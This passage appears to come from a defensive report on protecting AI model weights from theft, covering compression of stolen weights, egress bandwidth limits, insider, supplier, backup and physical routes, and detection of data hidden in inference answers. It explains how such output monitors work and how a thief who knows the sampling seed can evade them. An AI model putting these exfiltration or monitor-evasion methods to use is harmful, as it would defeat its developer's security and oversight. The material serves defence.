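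The thief may not need to send the whole terabyte. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model about 14-fold, then repaired most of the damage with a little extra training. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A company that runs its own model can't compress it this far because it needs the model to work immediately, but a thief can repair it later.

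That model originally used two bytes per parameter. The invented company uses one, so the same method would shrink its file about sevenfold. The factor for a trillion-parameter model is uncertain because Brown and colleagues fully tested only models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one lost more of its ability, though it also got much less repair training. They also found signs that bigger models may be easier to compress.

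A thief's estimated chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − d)^T, where d is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days the theft takes. The table uses an invented value of 5% for d.

| Egress limit | Time for 1 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time for the compressed copy | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | Over 99% | 19 minutes | Over 99% |
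| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 62% | 1.3 days | 93% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 1% | 13 days | 51% |

A limit that looks safe for the full file may therefore be far too loose for a compressed one. A limit also achieves little if nobody is watching for the transfer. In their scenario, Brown and colleagues assumed a daily detection chance of only 0.1%, which gives a thief a 91% chance of completing even the 93-day transfer.

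Slowing the theft of a model has some value even if the theft eventually succeeds. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model which takes months or years to steal may no longer be worth much by the time the theft is complete.

### Why the limit still works after the edge has failed

Suppose the thief has used a zero-day on the VPN gateway, moved to a researcher's laptop, and found an account with permission to read the weight store. He has now passed every identity check. If all traffic leaving the cluster and the store goes through a separate device that limits it to 10 Mbit/s, he still needs days to get the file out, because the passwords he has stolen don't let him raise that limit.

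This defence suits weights unusually well. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early case for it, pointing out that weights are much larger than emails and source code. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025. It eventually wants them low enough to make theft before detection very difficult "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". It also said the work had forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect other problems.

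The company in the example should put its bandwidth limit around the cluster and the store together, because the cluster reads the store at very high speed during training. The limit also has to apply to the total traffic across all connections. A hundred connections limited to 10 Mbit/s each add up to 1 Gbit/s, which would again let an attacker copy out the weights in 2.2 hours. If the company enforces the limit on its ordinary edge firewall, an attacker who takes over that firewall can remove the limit.

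The limit slows legitimate transfers too. If the company wants to run its model in another data centre, it will have to wait nine days for the copy to arrive. It will probably build a faster path, and a thief will look for that path. The company could keep the path switched off by default and require two people to approve each use.

The lowest workable limit depends on what customers receive. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service gets ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A million users would then receive 30 gigabytes a day, an average of 2.8 Mbit/s, so a limit of 10 Mbit/s leaves room for busy hours. If each user also gets one image a day, the service sends out about 1.5 TB daily, which is more than the size of the weights. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that assemble images, sound and video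 for users, with a low limit between them.

### Routes that don't pass through an edge device

RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a serious one. A researcher with access to the weight store doesn't need to get through the company's firewall. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses a valid login to copy a model to outside cloud storage. The transfer runs from one cloud service to another, so the office firewall never handles it. They also describe an accidental exposure, in which a training job saves its files where everyone on a shared cluster can read them.

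**Stolen sessions** give an outsider much the same access. The cloud provider's administration page is on the internet, so a thief with a copied login token may be able to open it from anywhere. Warp Panda got into Microsoft 365 accounts this way. If the stolen account belongs to an administrator who can change the egress limit, the thief can raise it before copying the weights. The company should give control of the limit to separate accounts.

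**Software suppliers** can put a thief directly inside the cluster. Training programs use many packages written by others, and a malicious update to one of them runs with the same permissions as the training job. The thief then has entry, credentials and access to the store, and only has to get the weights out. Anthropic says its employees' machines can run only approved programs. This stops unknown malware, but not malicious code in an approved package.

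**Cloud and data-centre operators** control the machines that run the company's software. The company can encrypt its stored weights with a key that the operator doesn't have, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. A dishonest administrator may then be able to read them from memory unless the chips support confidential computing. RAND adds that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

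**Physical access** lets a thief bypass the egress limit, since a 1 TB drive fits in a pocket. Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive if the key is stored elsewhere. A thief can also use a small device to control a computer remotely, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND mentions.

Backups can defeat the limit as well. If the company keeps an encrypted copy of the weights with an outside backup service, a thief who breaks into that service gets the large file without touching the company's network. He then needs only the key, which is typically 32 bytes and passes through a 10 Mbit/s limit in a fraction of a second. The company should keep its backups inside the same limit as the originals, or keep the key in hardware that never releases it.

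### Inference servers

An inference server has to hold the weights and answer the public, so the company cannot remove the weights from it or take it off the internet. An attacker who takes over a server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers sent to accounts they control. The total egress limit slows the theft, but the responses look like normal customer traffic.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's answers for hidden data. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick nearly the same tokens. The company records all requests and answers, and an isolated server checks a random sample this way. A hacked server that hides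 data in its answers has to change some tokens, and the changes show up as mismatches.

Uncompromised servers produce mismatches too, because AI chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief who stayed within this normal variation could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to carry stolen data. If a service sends out about as much data each day as its weights contain, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The calculation assumes that the checking server is uncompromised and that the thief has no other hidden channel, such as the timing of answers.

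The difficulty is deciding when to raise an alarm. A rule that wrongly flags one token in 10,000 would still raise several false alarms over 250 answers of a few hundred tokens each. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a version of the earlier rule that raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This version gave false alarms on nearly all streams of normal traffic and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed.

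Their own method gathers evidence over many answers. It begins with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a suspicious size and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight fixed before the answer arrives. On honest traffic the factor averages at most 1, so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. With an equal allowance for a bad estimate of q, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, however long the company keeps checking. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch.

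The method caught every simulated attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms in the tests. A thief who knows the seed can limit his changes to places where honest servers often differ. On one of the four models, such a thief sent 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection for all 250 answers in the test.

At that rate, leaking the full 1 TB would take about 260 trillion tokens. Even a very large service that generates 250 billion tokens a day would take almost three years to leak it, or about five months to leak the compressed copy. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would leak in only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers. Output checks can therefore make stealing the weights very slow, but they protect small secrets poorly. The tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters. A company would also have to remeasure its normal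 variation whenever it changed its servers.

### What the company should add next

This ranking puts first the measures that work against the most routes.

1. **A low limit on everything that leaves the cluster and the store, with people watching it.** This works against any thief who has to use the network, including most insiders and anyone who got in through a supplier. The company should set it for a compressed copy.
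2. **Fewer copies and fewer people who can read them.** The company should require two people to approve any full copy, and keep backups and their keys as well protected as the originals. Without this, a thief may find a copy that the limit doesn't cover.
3. **Checks on the inference servers' answers.** These cover only one route, but none of the six edge measures does much about it. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend that no message should leave an inference server unless it answers a recorded request. That rule is simpler than checking tokens, and the company could introduce it first.
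4. **Logins tied to a device, and control over which programs may run.** These make stolen sessions and unknown malware less useful. They rank lower because a thief can still work through an employee's own laptop or an approved package.
5. **Confidential computing.** It is the main technical defence against a dishonest cloud operator, but the company has to wait for hardware it can trust and can't build that itself.
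6. **A hidden mark in the weights.** Brown and colleagues embedded a code that could record when and where a copy was made, and could still read it after further training. They consider it the most attractive of the defences they tested, because it costs very little. The alternatives did worse: training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress, and a thief could largely undo a scheme that kept rearranging the weights. But a mark only helps the company trace a theft that has already happened, and they didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it.
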